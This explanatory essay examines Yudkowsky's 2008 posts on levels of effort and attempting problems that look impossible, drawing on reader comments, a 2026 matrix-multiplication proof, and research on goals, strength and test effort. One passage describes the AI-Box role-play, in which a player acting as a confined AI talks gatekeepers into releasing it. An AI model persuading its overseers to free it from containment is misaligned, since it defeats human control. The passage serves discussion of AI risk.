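# Yudkowsky's "On Doing the Impossible" and "Make an Extraordinary Effort"

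## The posts and their levels of effort

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published two short essays about effort, *On Doing the Impossible* on 6 October 2008 and *Make an Extraordinary Effort* the next day. In the first, he asks why capable people give up on problems that look impossible. In the second, he argues that trying as hard as one can is often not enough, because some problems require methods that the person facing them was never taught. A third essay, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, followed on 8 October.

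All three appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of reasoning that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky was 29 and had no university degree. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit he had helped start in 2000, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute first planned to develop AI through open-source software, but by 2008 Yudkowsky considered that strategy entirely wrong. His aim had become Friendly AI, his term for a superintelligent AI (one much more capable than any human in nearly every field) whose goals are reliably good for humanity. Researchers now work on the broader problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, which they call alignment.

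The three essays belong to a longer series on the same theme, which began with a post in March 2007 and resumed on 1 October 2008. A later book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, collects eight of the series' posts under the title *Challenging the Difficult*. Only the 8 October post ranks all the levels of effort, which Yudkowsky calls virtues, each higher than the last. The book text differs in places from the blog. For example, *On Doing the Impossible* uses the institute's new name and *Make an Extraordinary Effort* changes "businessman" to "businessperson", but neither change affects the ranking.

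### Ordinary effort and trying to try

One of the books Yudkowsky quotes describes a "strong" effort, which ranks below the named levels. The person works hard, feels the strain, and stops after deciding that they did the best they could. Apart from some discomfort, the person gives up little. Yudkowsky complains that almost any exertion will convince people they have done their best. He says he has seen this many times, but he cites no studies.

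*Trying to Try* (Yudkowsky, 2008), published six days earlier, explains how this happens. It starts from Yoda's line in *Star Wars* that there is no try, which Yudkowsky had once thought stupid, since nobody can simply decide to succeed. Someone who says "I'm going to flip that switch" wants the switch flipped and will look for the plan most likely to do it. No plan is certain to work, so the statement already allows for failure. Someone who says "I'm going to try to flip that switch" usually means the same thing, put more modestly. Taken literally, though, the goal is now to have a plan that might flip the switch, which a person can achieve without flipping it. Trying to try means aiming to have made an effort instead of aiming to succeed.

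In Yudkowsky's lottery example, a person who wants to try to make a million dollars can buy a ticket. If the person has one dollar left after lunch, the ticket may even seem the best use of the available resources, because the person also decides which resources count as available. The person can call the first plan that comes to mind optimal, and can always invent a worse one for comparison. Someone who asks instead what needs to be done may find that it takes three times their life savings, and must then produce the money or fail. Yudkowsky grants that trying to succeed and succeeding ought to be equivalent goals for a self-modifying AI, which would plan its own planning. In people the two goals differ, because being satisfied with a plan is very different from being satisfied with success.

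Several readers defended the word "try". Stuart Armstrong wrote under *Trying to Try* that he had tried to become a historian and failed, and had tried to become a mathematician and succeeded. He could have given up sleep for history, but he thought that would have been dumb, because superficial trying is the right amount for things that are hard and not very important. A reply to a similar comment adds that people who know a thing deserves only modest effort are trying the optimal amount and don't need to believe they did their best. Armstrong's case therefore limits Yudkowsky's advice to goals that matter a great deal, but it doesn't challenge what Yudkowsky says about self-deception. Alan Crowe, another reader, wrote that people also try in order to learn, as when a second rocket blows up like the first but this time someone is recording the telemetry.

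The next post, *Use the Try Harder, Luke*, makes the argument comically through an invented outtake in which the actor playing Luke Skywalker objects to a script where his character gives up after one attempt. A later essay, *There is no try*, suggests an exercise of refusing to use the word "try" for a few weeks and noticing when it meant useful action and when it meant waiting until it was acceptable to stop.

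### Tsuyoku naritai

The lowest of the named levels is *tsuyoku naritai*, Japanese for "I want to become stronger", the resolve to keep improving. In *Tsuyoku Naritai! (I Want to Become Stronger)* (March 2007), Yudkowsky imagines a player of the board game Go who might say it after losing an important match, after winning one, or even after becoming the greatest player of all time, because there is still room to improve. He also contrasts a student who checks the answers on a maths test a second time with one who remarks that no amount of checking can bring certainty. The second student sounds humbler but doesn't correct any mistakes.

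Yudkowsky criticizes people who confess a fault without a plan to correct it. On Yom Kippur, the Jewish day of atonement, Orthodox worshippers recite an alphabetical list of sins in Hebrew, and even a person who has stolen nothing all year recites the word for stealing. The list does not end with a promise to do better next year. Yudkowsky sees the same problem in people who say that everyone is biased but offer no plan to become less biased.

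A person at this level gives up the comfort of being content with who they are, and sometimes loses the goodwill of others, who may take a plan for improvement as a claim to be better than them. The weakness of this level is that improvement can be too slow. Someone who gets a little better every day may still not be good enough when it matters, and Yudkowsky notes in the ranking that sometimes a single failure is one too many.

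### Desperate effort

The next level is desperate effort, which means trying with all one's strength, as if one's life were at stake, by methods one already knows. Yudkowsky introduces it with two epigraphs. The first comes from the *Budoshoshinshu*, a primer for young samurai by Daidoji Yuzan, who held that a man will hardly reach even the average unless he intends to surpass others. The book's footnotes trace the second, the source of the remark about "strong" efforts, to *Flashing Steel*, a 1995 swordsmanship manual by Masayuki Shimabukuro, who tells the reader to make every worthwhile effort as though under physical attack.

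Shimabukuro calls this an "extraordinary effort", and the post takes its title from his phrase. But he is describing the level Yudkowsky calls "desperate". Yudkowsky uses "extraordinary" for the next level up.

Yudkowsky calls the desperate kind of effort *isshokenmei*. He says the word first meant the loyalty that a samurai offered in return for his position, contained characters for "life" and "land", and came to mean an all-out effort. The characters support the main point of his account, though they suggest the land more than the loyalty. The older form, 一所懸命, joins "one place" to "staking one's life", and the form now common, 一生懸命, replaces "one place" with "one lifetime". The two forms also fit a distinction Yudkowsky found in one source, between an all-out effort on a single point and a lifelong effort.

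Yudkowsky's example of why thinking can require a desperate effort is Robert Aumann, who shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics. Aumann proved that two people cannot disagree if they reason by the laws of probability from the same starting beliefs (their "priors") and their conclusions are common knowledge between them. He is also a believing Orthodox Jew. Yudkowsky, an atheist, takes this to show that someone can understand the mathematics of belief completely and still not apply it throughout his life. He thinks studying psychology would help, but that being rational also takes a desperate effort. This is his answer to people who ask why self-described "rationalists" do not do much better in life than others, since he thinks it takes a tremendous amount of rationality to stop making stupid mistakes.

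The example persuades only readers who already consider Aumann's faith a mistake, and the post doesn't argue that it is. A commenter on *Make an Extraordinary Effort* raised a difficulty for the example by asking where priors come from. Aumann's theorem doesn't explain this, and two people with different priors can both follow the mathematics and still disagree permanently.

Another reader, Daniel Burfoot, doubted that anyone could train for such an effort. He said a marathon runner can get up at six and run ten miles, but he could think of no equivalent for rationality. He suggested that this is why raw intelligence seems to decide contests of reasoning. Yudkowsky called the suggestion very deep, though he was unsure how true it was. He recalled that he had complained about the lack of a practice method in his first post on the blog.

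Desperate physical effort takes a burst of willpower and may cause an injury. It adds force but not direction. One of the first commenters said bluntly that results depend only on getting cause and effect right, not on how hard anyone works. Yudkowsky makes the same point with an example about a truck.

### Extraordinary effort

Anyone who can summon their willpower for thirty seconds can lift more than usual, but nobody can lift a truck that way. Moving the truck takes an extraordinary effort, which means trying in ways that one was not trained in and that others do not expect or perhaps even understand, and accepting the added risk. A desperate person may never make such an effort, because straining harder at the bumper feels like doing everything possible.

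Yudkowsky also compares Japan with the United States. Japan has a ready phrase for desperate effort and, he says, more studious students. Yet its scientists had not overtaken American ones, and it did not come to dominate the world as many people in the 1980s had expected. He explains this by contrasting the Western proverb that the squeaky wheel gets the grease with the Japanese one that the nail that sticks up gets hammered down. He concludes that taking risks and leaving the herd must count for at least as much as desperate effort.

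The argument depends on desperate effort being unusually common in Japan, and a commenter with experience of the country denied that the phrase *isshokenmei* shows this. He wrote that schools drill it into children from nursery age and that it has long since lost any deep meaning. A parent who says it before an exam means little more than "try your best". If he was right, the word now means the ordinary "strong" effort that Yudkowsky contrasted it with. Another commenter brought up *ganbatte*, a more everyday exhortation. The Idler's *Japan rebels against go for it culture* describes it as an all-purpose call to work harder that has lately drawn criticism in Japan.

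Other readers disputed the claim about results. One linked to an August 2008 news item, according to which the United States had just passed Japan in patent applications for the first time since 1963. The same reader pointed out that the comparison looks very different after adjusting for population. The totals were roughly equal, but the United States had well over twice as many people, so Japan had far more applications per person. The replies under *Make an Extraordinary Effort* were mostly about whether patents measure innovation at all. Some people patent every idea they have, whatever its merit, while open-source programmers and university researchers often patent nothing. A company can cover one invention with a single large patent or ten small ones, and the two countries' patent offices may require different degrees of novelty. One participant concluded that the counts were weak evidence,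 which seems fair.

The evidence for Yudkowsky's side was also weak. The day after the post, a commenter reported that two Americans and a Japanese scientist based in the United States had won the Nobel prize in chemistry. But the physics prize, announced a day earlier, had gone in part to Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa, who did their work in Japan. The two countries differ in too many ways for prizes or patents to isolate the effect of conformity, and Yudkowsky himself warns that the West hears only a selection of what Eastern culture contains. The truck example is enough to illustrate his distinction without the comparison to Japan.

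### Why the higher level is more dangerous

Yudkowsky ranks extraordinary effort above desperate effort but also calls it more dangerous. Someone who strains at a heavy weight may tear a muscle or even do permanent damage, but someone who tries a creative idea for moving a truck may blow it up, along with any bystanders. The risk is greater partly because a desperate effort mostly endangers the person who makes it, while an unusual method can fail in ways nobody prepared for and harm people who had no say.

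His second illustration compares the motives of two businessmen. One makes a desperate effort to earn profits to avoid bankruptcy, while the other goes to extraordinary lengths to earn them so that he can hide an embezzlement. The embezzler shows more initiative, but everyone would be better off if he showed less.

The third case is a childhood friend of Yudkowsky's younger brother, who wanted to change the rules of a well-designed game because ordinary rules of any kind bored him. Yudkowsky told the boy to break rules only when he had an overwhelmingly good reason, and promised that this would bring him more than enough trouble for a lifetime. This is sound advice for a bored child but a weak safeguard, because the embezzler presumably thinks his reason is overwhelming too, and the post includes no test that people could use to tell whether their own reasons are good or bad.

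One reader saw a conflict with Yudkowsky's own project, which required getting Friendly AI right on the first try. The reader asked whether people should take risks now or proceed slowly and aim for perfection, and whether anyone could master the blade without beginning to cut. A later reply on *Make an Extraordinary Effort* recommended an expected-utility calculation, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. If one slip with a sword would almost certainly take off your leg, you practise with a foam one until you are a master. That works wherever a harmless version of the task exists.

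### The ten-year detour

Yudkowsky applied the idea to his own career. People kept telling him to go to college, get a master's degree and a doctorate, and publish many papers on ordinary subjects, because otherwise scientists and investors would not listen to him. He replied that this meant a detour of at least ten years, even if he tested out of the bachelor's degree. He wondered whether they really believed that humanity could survive if everyone did everything the default way. He gave a similar answer to people who called work on Friendly AI futile.

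A commenter thought Yudkowsky had overlooked a shortcut, which is to "test out of" every rung of the academic ladder by publishing several well-respected papers in top journals, not necessarily on ordinary subjects. This is a good objection because it describes an unusual route within the system. But the papers would still have taken years, and reviewers would have had to accept a subject that few academics took seriously in 2008. Still, Yudkowsky treats the ten years as a requirement for academic standing, when they are a requirement of only one path to it.

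He preferred a small, privately funded project, which he called the "brain in a box in a basement" model. He did not want a plan that relied on even a tenth of people thinking outside their comfort zone, and private funding required only a tiny fraction of humanity to spend more than five seconds on an unfamiliar question. He did not recommend strangeness for its own sake, and agreed that keeping things as ordinary as possible can be a useful rule, since the risks of each departure add up. But he was stunned by how often people treated a single unusual element in a plan as an absolute obstacle, without considering the drawbacks of being ordinary. One commenter added that nobody has the energy to be extraordinary at everything, so it is best to pick a few areas and get by in the rest.

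Apart from its dangers, even a well-chosen extraordinary effort can fail to solve the problem. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* Yudkowsky imagines a person who leaves the comfort zone, brainstorms for five minutes, produces wacky ideas, finds that none is good enough, and stops. This level requires thinking without knowing whether one is doing the right thing, and the person has done some of that. If the goal was to make an extraordinary effort, the person has succeeded. This is a more adventurous form of trying to try, which is why Yudkowsky added another level, attempting the impossible, at which only a solution counts.

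## Attempting what looks impossible

Two days before he ranked the levels of effort, Yudkowsky argued in *On Doing the Impossible* that "impossible" usually describes how much the speaker knows, and that people who overlook this give up before they have learned anything about the problem. He was answering the objection that attempting the impossible sounds like bad advice, since nobody can succeed at what truly cannot be done.

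### Two meanings of "impossible"

Yudkowsky distinguishes two uses of the word "impossible." The first means that someone has a mathematical proof that a thing cannot be done, given stated axioms. The second means "I can't see any way to do that." He admits that whenever he had called something impossible himself, he had meant the second.

A claim of the first kind requires a good understanding of the subject. Because people understand gears, they can prove that no set of gears obeying known physics will make a perpetual motion machine. They also know roughly how stars burn, so they know building one from scratch would be very hard. Yudkowsky says that problems like these are bad ones to practise doing the impossible on.

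The second kind comes from confusion. A person who doesn't understand a subject can't think of any way to solve a problem in it. But confusion is a fact about the person, so it doesn't show how much work will be left once it clears. Yudkowsky thinks a problem may look far less difficult after a year or two of study, especially if it is one of the confusing problems that intimidate people most.

Someone who believes the first impression never does that study, so the problem keeps looking impossible. This seems to confirm that there was no point in starting. One reader, Julian Morrison, commented on Yudkowsky's post that he tended to give up quickly on even medium-hard problems and then assume he couldn't do them.

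Yudkowsky makes his promise only to people who have enough native ability to make progress and who avoid blind alleys or get back out of them. Both conditions are reasonable, but nobody can check them in advance. They also make the advice hard to refute, because someone who fails after five years can always conclude that they lacked the ability or took a wrong turn.

"On Doing the Impossible" began as an attempt to understand the advice to "persevere," which is common among high achievers. Yudkowsky had thought it meant working 14 hours a day, which he could not do, and he consoled himself that output matters more than input. He later decided that perseverance applies on three timescales. Over seconds, it means not running away at the first sign of difficulty. Over hours, it means doing the work, and over years, it means staying with the problem even when other work would be more personally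 rewarding. He had to learn the first and still struggles with the second, but the third comes naturally to him. Calling a problem impossible takes only seconds, so someone who fails at the first timescale never reaches the other two.

The mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask other scientists what the important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. Yudkowsky answers that important problems often look frightening and may bring no reward for ten years, whereas a safer topic can bring ten publications a year. He says this is why so few philosophers try to explain consciousness in terms of simpler parts. He thought that most researchers who aimed at general AI were not exceptions, because they had joined the field believing they had found the key and would finish in five years.

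### Yudkowsky's own case

Most of the evidence in the post comes from Yudkowsky's own career. When he first decided to work on AI, he pictured forty years of effort, a Manhattan Project, planetary computing networks, millions of programmers and perhaps augmented humans. He came to see this as a common mistake. People who don't know how to solve a problem imagine an enormous project to solve it, and its size makes them feel they know the answer. One man on an AI mailing list, for example, kept saying that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars.

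The estimate didn't discourage Yudkowsky, because he had also calculated how many people die during each hour of delay. About 150,000 people die every day, or some 6,000 an hour. He decided that making the "intelligence explosion" (the point at which AI rapidly improves itself) happen one hour earlier would be a reasonable achievement for a career.

In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote a long treatise on how to build a self-improving AI. Brian Atkins, who had just sold his company Hypermart, emailed to ask whether a team of reasonable size could do it. Yudkowsky replied that it would take a Manhattan Project and thirty years, and for a while the two considered a dot-com startup to raise the money. A year or two later Yudkowsky heard about open-source software and thought that a small organization could at least do preliminary work, such as designing new programming languages. That organization became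 Yudkowsky's institute, with Atkins as its founding funder. Yudkowsky tells the story to show that a year of thinking had made the path look shorter.

Looking back, Yudkowsky concluded that he had overestimated the difficulty of almost every important problem. Yet the total amount of work had grown because, as he learned more, he added problems to his "to do" list that he had at first dismissed as impossible, including a precise theory of intelligence and Friendly AI. He thinks he was lucky not to see the whole task at the start, because he would probably have "burst into flames".

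This account shows that a feeling of impossibility can fade, but it is less clear whether it faded because Yudkowsky understood the problems better. He had not built a general AI by 2008, so he was reporting only that the problems had come to look easier. Someone who had simply got used to a problem, or adopted a mistaken plan, might report the same thing. Yudkowsky's open-source strategy, which was mistaken, had also made the problem look slightly less impossible.

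His account also can't show how often such persistence succeeds, because people who spend ten years on a problem and get nowhere seldom write essays recommending perseverance. A commenter, bfinn, wanted a list of solved problems that almost all experts had once thought insoluble. His first suggestion was public-key encryption, which keeps a message secret even from an eavesdropper who knows how it was encoded. Such a list would be better than one person's memory, but it would still leave out the failures. To estimate the odds, someone would have to count how many of the problems that experts called impossible in a given year had been solved decades later, which Yudkowsky doesn't do.

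### Matrix multiplication in 2026

A computer science problem that AI settled in autumn 2026 illustrates both meanings of "impossible". It concerns how many steps it takes to multiply two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The obvious method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to share work between the entries of the answer, which reduced the number to about n^2.81. The lowest power that any method can approach is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. It cannot be less than 2, because a method has to produce all n² entries.

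Progress below Strassen's figure was slow. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that the method researchers had relied on for decades had reached its limit with a record set that year. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, reports that the old method eventually reached 2.371177, and that OpenAI then used a different approach to get below 2.258 in September 2026 and down to 9/4, or 2.25, in October.

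*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains that the new approach starts from polynomials. Multiplying two polynomials with 100 coefficients each takes 10,000 multiplications if you multiply every pair of coefficients. But the product has only 199 coefficients, so you can instead evaluate both polynomials at 199 points, multiply the two values at each point, and work out the product from the results. This takes much less computation. The simplest case of polynomial multiplication, a constant times a polynomial, is the same calculation as the simplest case of matrix multiplication, a number times a row of numbers.

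The proof breaks polynomial products that take little computation into pieces of this simple kind and assembles the pieces into a large matrix product. It relies heavily on getting more out of each polynomial product than it seems to contain. In one step, a large product yields three smaller ones. The lowest coefficients of one polynomial give the first, the highest give the second, and a technique based on approximation allows a third.

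Amanov and colleagues extended the result to every field (the relevant kind of number system). They also proved that no combination of these ingredients can get below 9/4. This impossibility proof covered only one set of tools, so in October a different method might still have done better. Yudkowsky's definition includes this restriction, since a proof of the first kind holds only given its stated axioms.

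On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no method can multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4. Maier (2026) describes how it works in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If some algorithm did better, it could be used to repeatedly shrink a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem sets a minimum size for these networks, and repeated shrinking would take them below it, so the algorithm cannot exist. The paper also gives a minimum of half of n^(9/4) multiplications or divisions for n × n matrices. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, that is 500 million operations for an answer with 100 million entries.

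OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean version leaves out division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that, at least over infinite fields, allowing division doesn't change the exponent. Go Check Yourself independently rebuilt the Lean proof and confirmed it with two separate checking programs (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

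The October result fits Yudkowsky's argument well. For years nobody could see a way far below 2.37, and the obstacle turned out to be the method they were using. Maier suggests that the methods stalled there because the true value is not 2. But 2.25 is well below 2.37, so researchers could not tell from the stall how close they were to the limit.

The November result had looked out of reach. The best earlier lower bounds showed only that the cost is at least a constant multiple of n², such as 2.5n², which doesn't rule out an exponent of 2. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected a proof of any higher exponent to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in his field. The task had seemed impossible in the second sense, and completing it proved that something is impossible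 in the first sense.

The same example shows a mistake that Yudkowsky's post doesn't discuss. Aaronson recalls that over the decades he often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" that the exponent was 2, though there was no strong argument for it. They were wrong, and no amount of perseverance would have produced the algorithm they hoped for. Julian Morrison had taken from Yudkowsky's post the lesson that "there is no cliff until you can prove it", but here the limit existed all along, and the proof came more than fifty years after people started looking for the algorithm.

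The episode is also poor evidence for the value of perseverance. Capable human researchers had worked on the exponent for decades, and an AI found both proofs. The episode supports Yudkowsky's point about the word "impossible" more than it supports his advice to individuals.

### Intending to solve the problem

*On Doing the Impossible* gives reasons for starting on a problem that looks impossible. The post of 8 October (in its book version on Read the Sequences) is about the state of mind in which to continue. Yudkowsky says a person must really intend to solve the problem, because someone who is only trying to try will stop once they have made an effort.

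Yudkowsky tells readers to intend to succeed without raising their estimate of their chances at all. People who talk themselves into confidence may try less hard because they trust the universe to be fair enough to reward them, while people who are sure they will fail don't hold their ideas to a high enough standard. He wants people to stay between the two, which he admits is very uncomfortable, and to keep in mind why the problem looks insoluble, because someone who forgets this will accept a false solution. He adds that a person who can state exactly why something is impossible is often close to solving it.

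He also declines to say how likely such an attempt is to succeed, because the answer depends heavily on his own choices and on things he doesn't know. One reader replied that such uncertain cases most need an "outside view", an estimate based on how similar attempts have turned out. This is sensible in principle, but it requires a record of failed attempts as well as successful ones.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a role-play he calls the AI-Box Experiment, in which he played an AI confined to a computer and another person played a gatekeeper who could let it out. The gatekeeper had to keep talking with him by text for a set minimum time, but could refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none. Yudkowsky stood to lose $10 in the first game and $20 in the second, and he won both. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he played three more games,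 winning the first and losing the other two. He stopped there because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

The players agreed never to reveal what they had said. Yudkowsky did not want people to read a transcript and insist that they would have acted differently. Readers objected that secret data have no place in science, and that a gatekeeper might have conspired with him or let him win to draw attention to the dangers of AI. One gatekeeper denied that there had been any underhanded tricks. That is some evidence that that gatekeeper's game was fair, but outsiders cannot learn from the games how Yudkowsky won, or whether intending to win made any difference. He also concedes that the task never seemed impossible to him, which makes it an odd example of attempting the impossible.

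Another reader asked what the category adds to "very hard". It describes what the person knows, not the problem itself. Yudkowsky agrees that Friendly AI, for example, is "not truly impossible". When a task is very hard but understood, like building a star, people can see roughly what it would require and decide whether it is worth doing. They can't make that estimate if they see no route. The word "impossible" describes that situation, but it also encourages people to give up. One commenter on *On Doing the Impossible* asked Yudkowsky to put the word in quotation marks whenever he used it in this sense, which would have removed much of the confusion.

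### Starting with easier problems

Phil Goetz raised a more serious objection under Yudkowsky's post. He wrote that philosophers had worked on "impossible" problems for thousands of years, and that science began when some of them gave up and chose problems they had a chance of solving. He argued that this approach eventually led to solutions for most of the "impossible" problems too. If he is right, a good answer to Hamming's second question is that a scientist may do more for the important problems by working on something else.

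Goetz didn't give examples, but another commenter mentioned Christiaan Huygens, who was ill in bed when he noticed that the pendulums of his clocks always ended up swinging in opposite directions. The same effect, coupled oscillation, was later found in lasers and fireflies. Matrix multiplication also partly supports Goetz. The October proof relied on the ease of multiplying polynomials and on a general theory Strassen had developed in the 1980s for comparing such calculations.

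Solving small problems doesn't always lead to solving large ones, though. Eric Falkenstein complained in the same discussion that popular economists had explained why sumo wrestlers cheat, while the profession still didn't understand business cycles, growth or inequality. He granted that working on small problems was better than banging one's head against a wall.

Goetz's argument also depends on the word "eventually". He describes how a whole community made progress over centuries, whereas Yudkowsky advises a person who wants a particular problem solved within a lifetime. It makes sense for most people to work on tractable problems and wait for the results to add up if there is no deadline, but when there is one, somebody has to look at the hard problem directly, if only to find out which of the easier ones would help.

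### When to stick to the possible

Yudkowsky doesn't recommend the attempt to everyone. He writes that "all of the people most of the time, should stick to the possible", and he calls the idea of never giving up ridiculous. He compares the decision to a poker game in which talent is only the ante and the chips are the years of a person's life. A commenter who had played poker professionally for twenty years pointed out that Yudkowsky meant "buy-in", the whole sum a player puts at risk, since an ante is only the small stake for a single hand.

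Yudkowsky thinks a person has reason to attempt what looks impossible if they can imagine something worse than wasting their life, or want something more than the years it might take. He thinks anyone who could not bear to fail should do something else. Losing one of his AI-box games left him wrecked for that day and the next. He also sees nothing heroic in making more effort than a problem needs, and would take an easy shortcut if one really existed.

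These limits help a person decide whether to begin, but are of little use in deciding when to stop. Yudkowsky calls learning when to lose hope an important skill, yet neither post explains how to learn it. Someone who has worked for five years without progress may be about to clear up the confusion, using an approach that won't work, or looking for something that doesn't exist, like the people who hoped to multiply matrices with an exponent of 2.

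## Do people stop short of their full capacity?

Yudkowsky makes two claims about effort that need different evidence. The first is that people stop early and believe they have done their best. The second is that even someone who uses all their strength will fail if the method is wrong. For the first claim, *Make an Extraordinary Effort* (on Read the Sequences) offers only martial-arts quotations and Yudkowsky's own observation, with no measurements.

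The closest test comes from the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who spent decades comparing people told to "do your best" with people given a specific, difficult target. In a 2002 review of that work, they reported that the people with targets did better by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations, a moderate to large difference. They argue that "do your best" refers to no outside standard, so each person decides what counts as their best, which is close to Yudkowsky's complaint.

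In a 1975 field study, Latham and James Baldes reported that logging drivers who were told to do their best loaded their trucks to about 60% of the legal weight. After being given a target of 94%, the drivers were loading to more than 90% within a few months, for no extra pay. The study compared the same drivers before and after they got the target, so something else could have contributed. It also doesn't show that they had been fooling themselves, because a driver can see that a truck has room for more logs.

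### How much strength people hold back

Strength is a good place to look for unused capacity because a muscle has a physical maximum. In *Some factors modifying the expression of human strength*, Ikai and Steinhaus (1961) had people pull as hard as they could with the muscles that bend the elbow. They tried to change the result with a loud noise, the person's own shout, hypnosis, alcohol, adrenaline and amphetamine. The average changes ranged from a gain of 26.5% to a loss of 31%. They concluded that people normally perform below their physical limit because of "acquired inhibitions", learned restraints that a shock or a drug can remove.

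Later studies have also found that shouting increases strength. Takarada and Nozaki (2021), in *Shouting strengthens maximal voluntary force and is associated with augmented pupillary dilation*, asked 19 Japanese students to squeeze a handgrip as hard as possible, with and without a shout. Shouting raised average force from 260 to 304 newtons, or about 17%. Ikai and Steinhaus had found a gain of 12%, and a 2012 study of martial artists found 9.5%. A follow-up, *Shouting strengthens voluntary force during sustained maximal effort*, found the same effect in longer efforts.

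The students knew when they were shouting, though, and may have expected it to make them stronger. The physiological evidence is mixed. A magnetic pulse to the brain briefly silences a working muscle, and this pause was shorter when the students shouted, which suggests weaker inhibition. But the electrical activity in the muscle did not increase significantly.

Hypnosis produced a strength gain of about 25% in 1961, and later researchers have struggled to repeat it. Dittrich, Agostino and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of hypnotic suggestion on knee extensor neuromuscular properties*, tested 13 volunteers chosen because they responded to hypnotic suggestion. A hypnotherapist told them they were getting stronger, but this didn't increase their maximum leg force or help them hold a lighter push for significantly longer. De Giorgio, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of post-hypnotic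 suggestion on muscular performance*, found no significant effect on grip in 30 people. They also describe an experiment in which hypnosis added 14.8% to the heaviest weight that trained men could lift once. All these samples are small, and the studies used different muscles and suggestions, so hypnosis may work for some people and tasks.

Physiologists can also measure the reserve directly. They stimulate the nerve with an electric current while a person pulls as hard as possible, and any extra force shows that the person was not using the whole muscle. *Age-related Deficits in Voluntary Activation* (Rozand, Sundberg and colleagues, 2020) covers 54 studies that compared young and old adults. Average activation in young adults was above 90% in most of them. For the muscles that bend the elbow, which Ikai and Steinhaus had tested, activation in young adults was 95 to 98% in the studies using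 electric current.

That leaves little room for a gain of 25%. The percentages don't measure spare strength exactly, because *The Non-linear Relationship between Muscle Voluntary Activation Level and Voluntary Force* (Huang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) shows that activation and force don't rise in proportion. Perhaps people who have practised a movement, with an experimenter urging them on, also hold back less than people who are simply asked to pull hard. Still, the healthy young adults in these studies could use nearly all of a muscle at will. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that a burst of willpower lets people lift somewhat more than usual, but it doesn't suggest that they have a lot of unused strength.

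### Paying pupils to try harder

Schoolwork is closer to the kind of effort Yudkowsky was writing about. In *Measuring Success in Education* (2019), Gneezy, List and colleagues gave tenth-grade pupils 25 minutes to answer 25 maths questions from PISA, an international test on which Shanghai had ranked first in 2012 and the United States 36th. Just before they started, a randomly chosen half of the pupils learned that they could earn money. The Americans in this group each received an envelope with 25 one-dollar bills and lost a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. Because the offer was a surprise, it could affect only how hard they worked during the test.

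The 447 Americans came from two high schools. Unpaid pupils answered 10.2 questions correctly on average, and payment raised that by about 1.3. An earlier version of the paper, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017), reports that unpaid pupils left many of the later questions blank. Paid pupils attempted about 10 percentage points more of the questions in the second half, and a larger share of their answers were right, so they were not just guessing. The researchers estimated that the same extra effort on the real test would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th, though the rise would be smaller if other countries paid their pupils too.

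Sally Sadoff, one of the researchers, told The Hechinger Report that American students "aren't really trying as hard as they could". The experiment supports her claim, at least for these two schools and a test with nothing at stake. It doesn't show that the pupils believed they were doing their best, and someone who leaves the last five questions blank on such a test probably knows they could try harder.

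Payment made no detectable difference in Shanghai, where unpaid pupils averaged 20.5. The team ran the Shanghai part again in 2018 (Gneezy, 2018), raising the number of pupils there from 280 to 656. The first round had shown a puzzling apparent gain of 1.13 questions among Shanghai boys, but with all the data their gain was only 0.07.

The Shanghai pupils may already have been working at their limit, but their result doesn't prove it. Each further bit of effort is harder for someone who is already trying hard, so the same $25 would increase their effort less even if they had more to give.

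According to Quartz's *American kids perform better on standardized tests when you pay them*, education researcher Gema Zamarro and her colleagues suggest that fading effort may instead reflect conscientiousness and self-control, which could matter as much as maths or reading. On this view, being able to keep trying is part of a person's capacity, so it makes less sense to say that someone who stops trying has unused capacity. Still, many of the American pupils kept going when they were offered money.

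### When more effort is not enough

The American results also support Yudkowsky's claim that effort fails without the right method. Payment led pupils at every level to attempt more questions, but scores rose mainly among those already expected to get more than about 11 out of 25. These pupils gained about 2.5 points, while weaker pupils gained 0.8, which could have been chance. Gneezy and his colleagues suggest that the weaker pupils may not have understood the material.

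Research on goals has found something similar. Robert Wood, Anthony Mento and Locke pooled earlier studies in 1987 and found that hard targets helped most on simple tasks such as reacting quickly (0.76 standard deviations) and least on complex ones such as scientific work (0.42). On an unfamiliar task, a target for finding methods can work better than a target for results. Dawn Winters and Latham showed this in 1996 with students who had to draw up class timetables under complicated rules. Those given a target number of methods to discover did better than those given a target number of timetables or told to do their best.

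This is good evidence for the distinction between desperate and extraordinary effort. The students with a target for timetables had a reason to work harder at the method they were already using, while the others had a reason to look for a different one. But the experimenters knew that better methods existed, and a person facing a problem that looks impossible doesn't know that.

In one of the psychologists Brian Lucas and Loran Nordgren's 2015 experiments, 24 students spent ten minutes listing dishes for a Thanksgiving dinner, then predicted how many more they could think of in another ten minutes. They expected about 10 and produced about 15, and other people rated the later ideas as more creative, on average, than the earlier ones. Comedians writing endings for a scene also underestimated how many more they could produce.

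In 2020 Lucas and Nordgren described a related mistake called the "creative cliff illusion". People expected their ideas to become less creative as a session went on, but the ideas' creativity ratings stayed level or rose. Lucas and Nordgren think people notice ideas coming more slowly and assume the ideas are also getting worse. People with more experience of creative work were less prone to the mistake.

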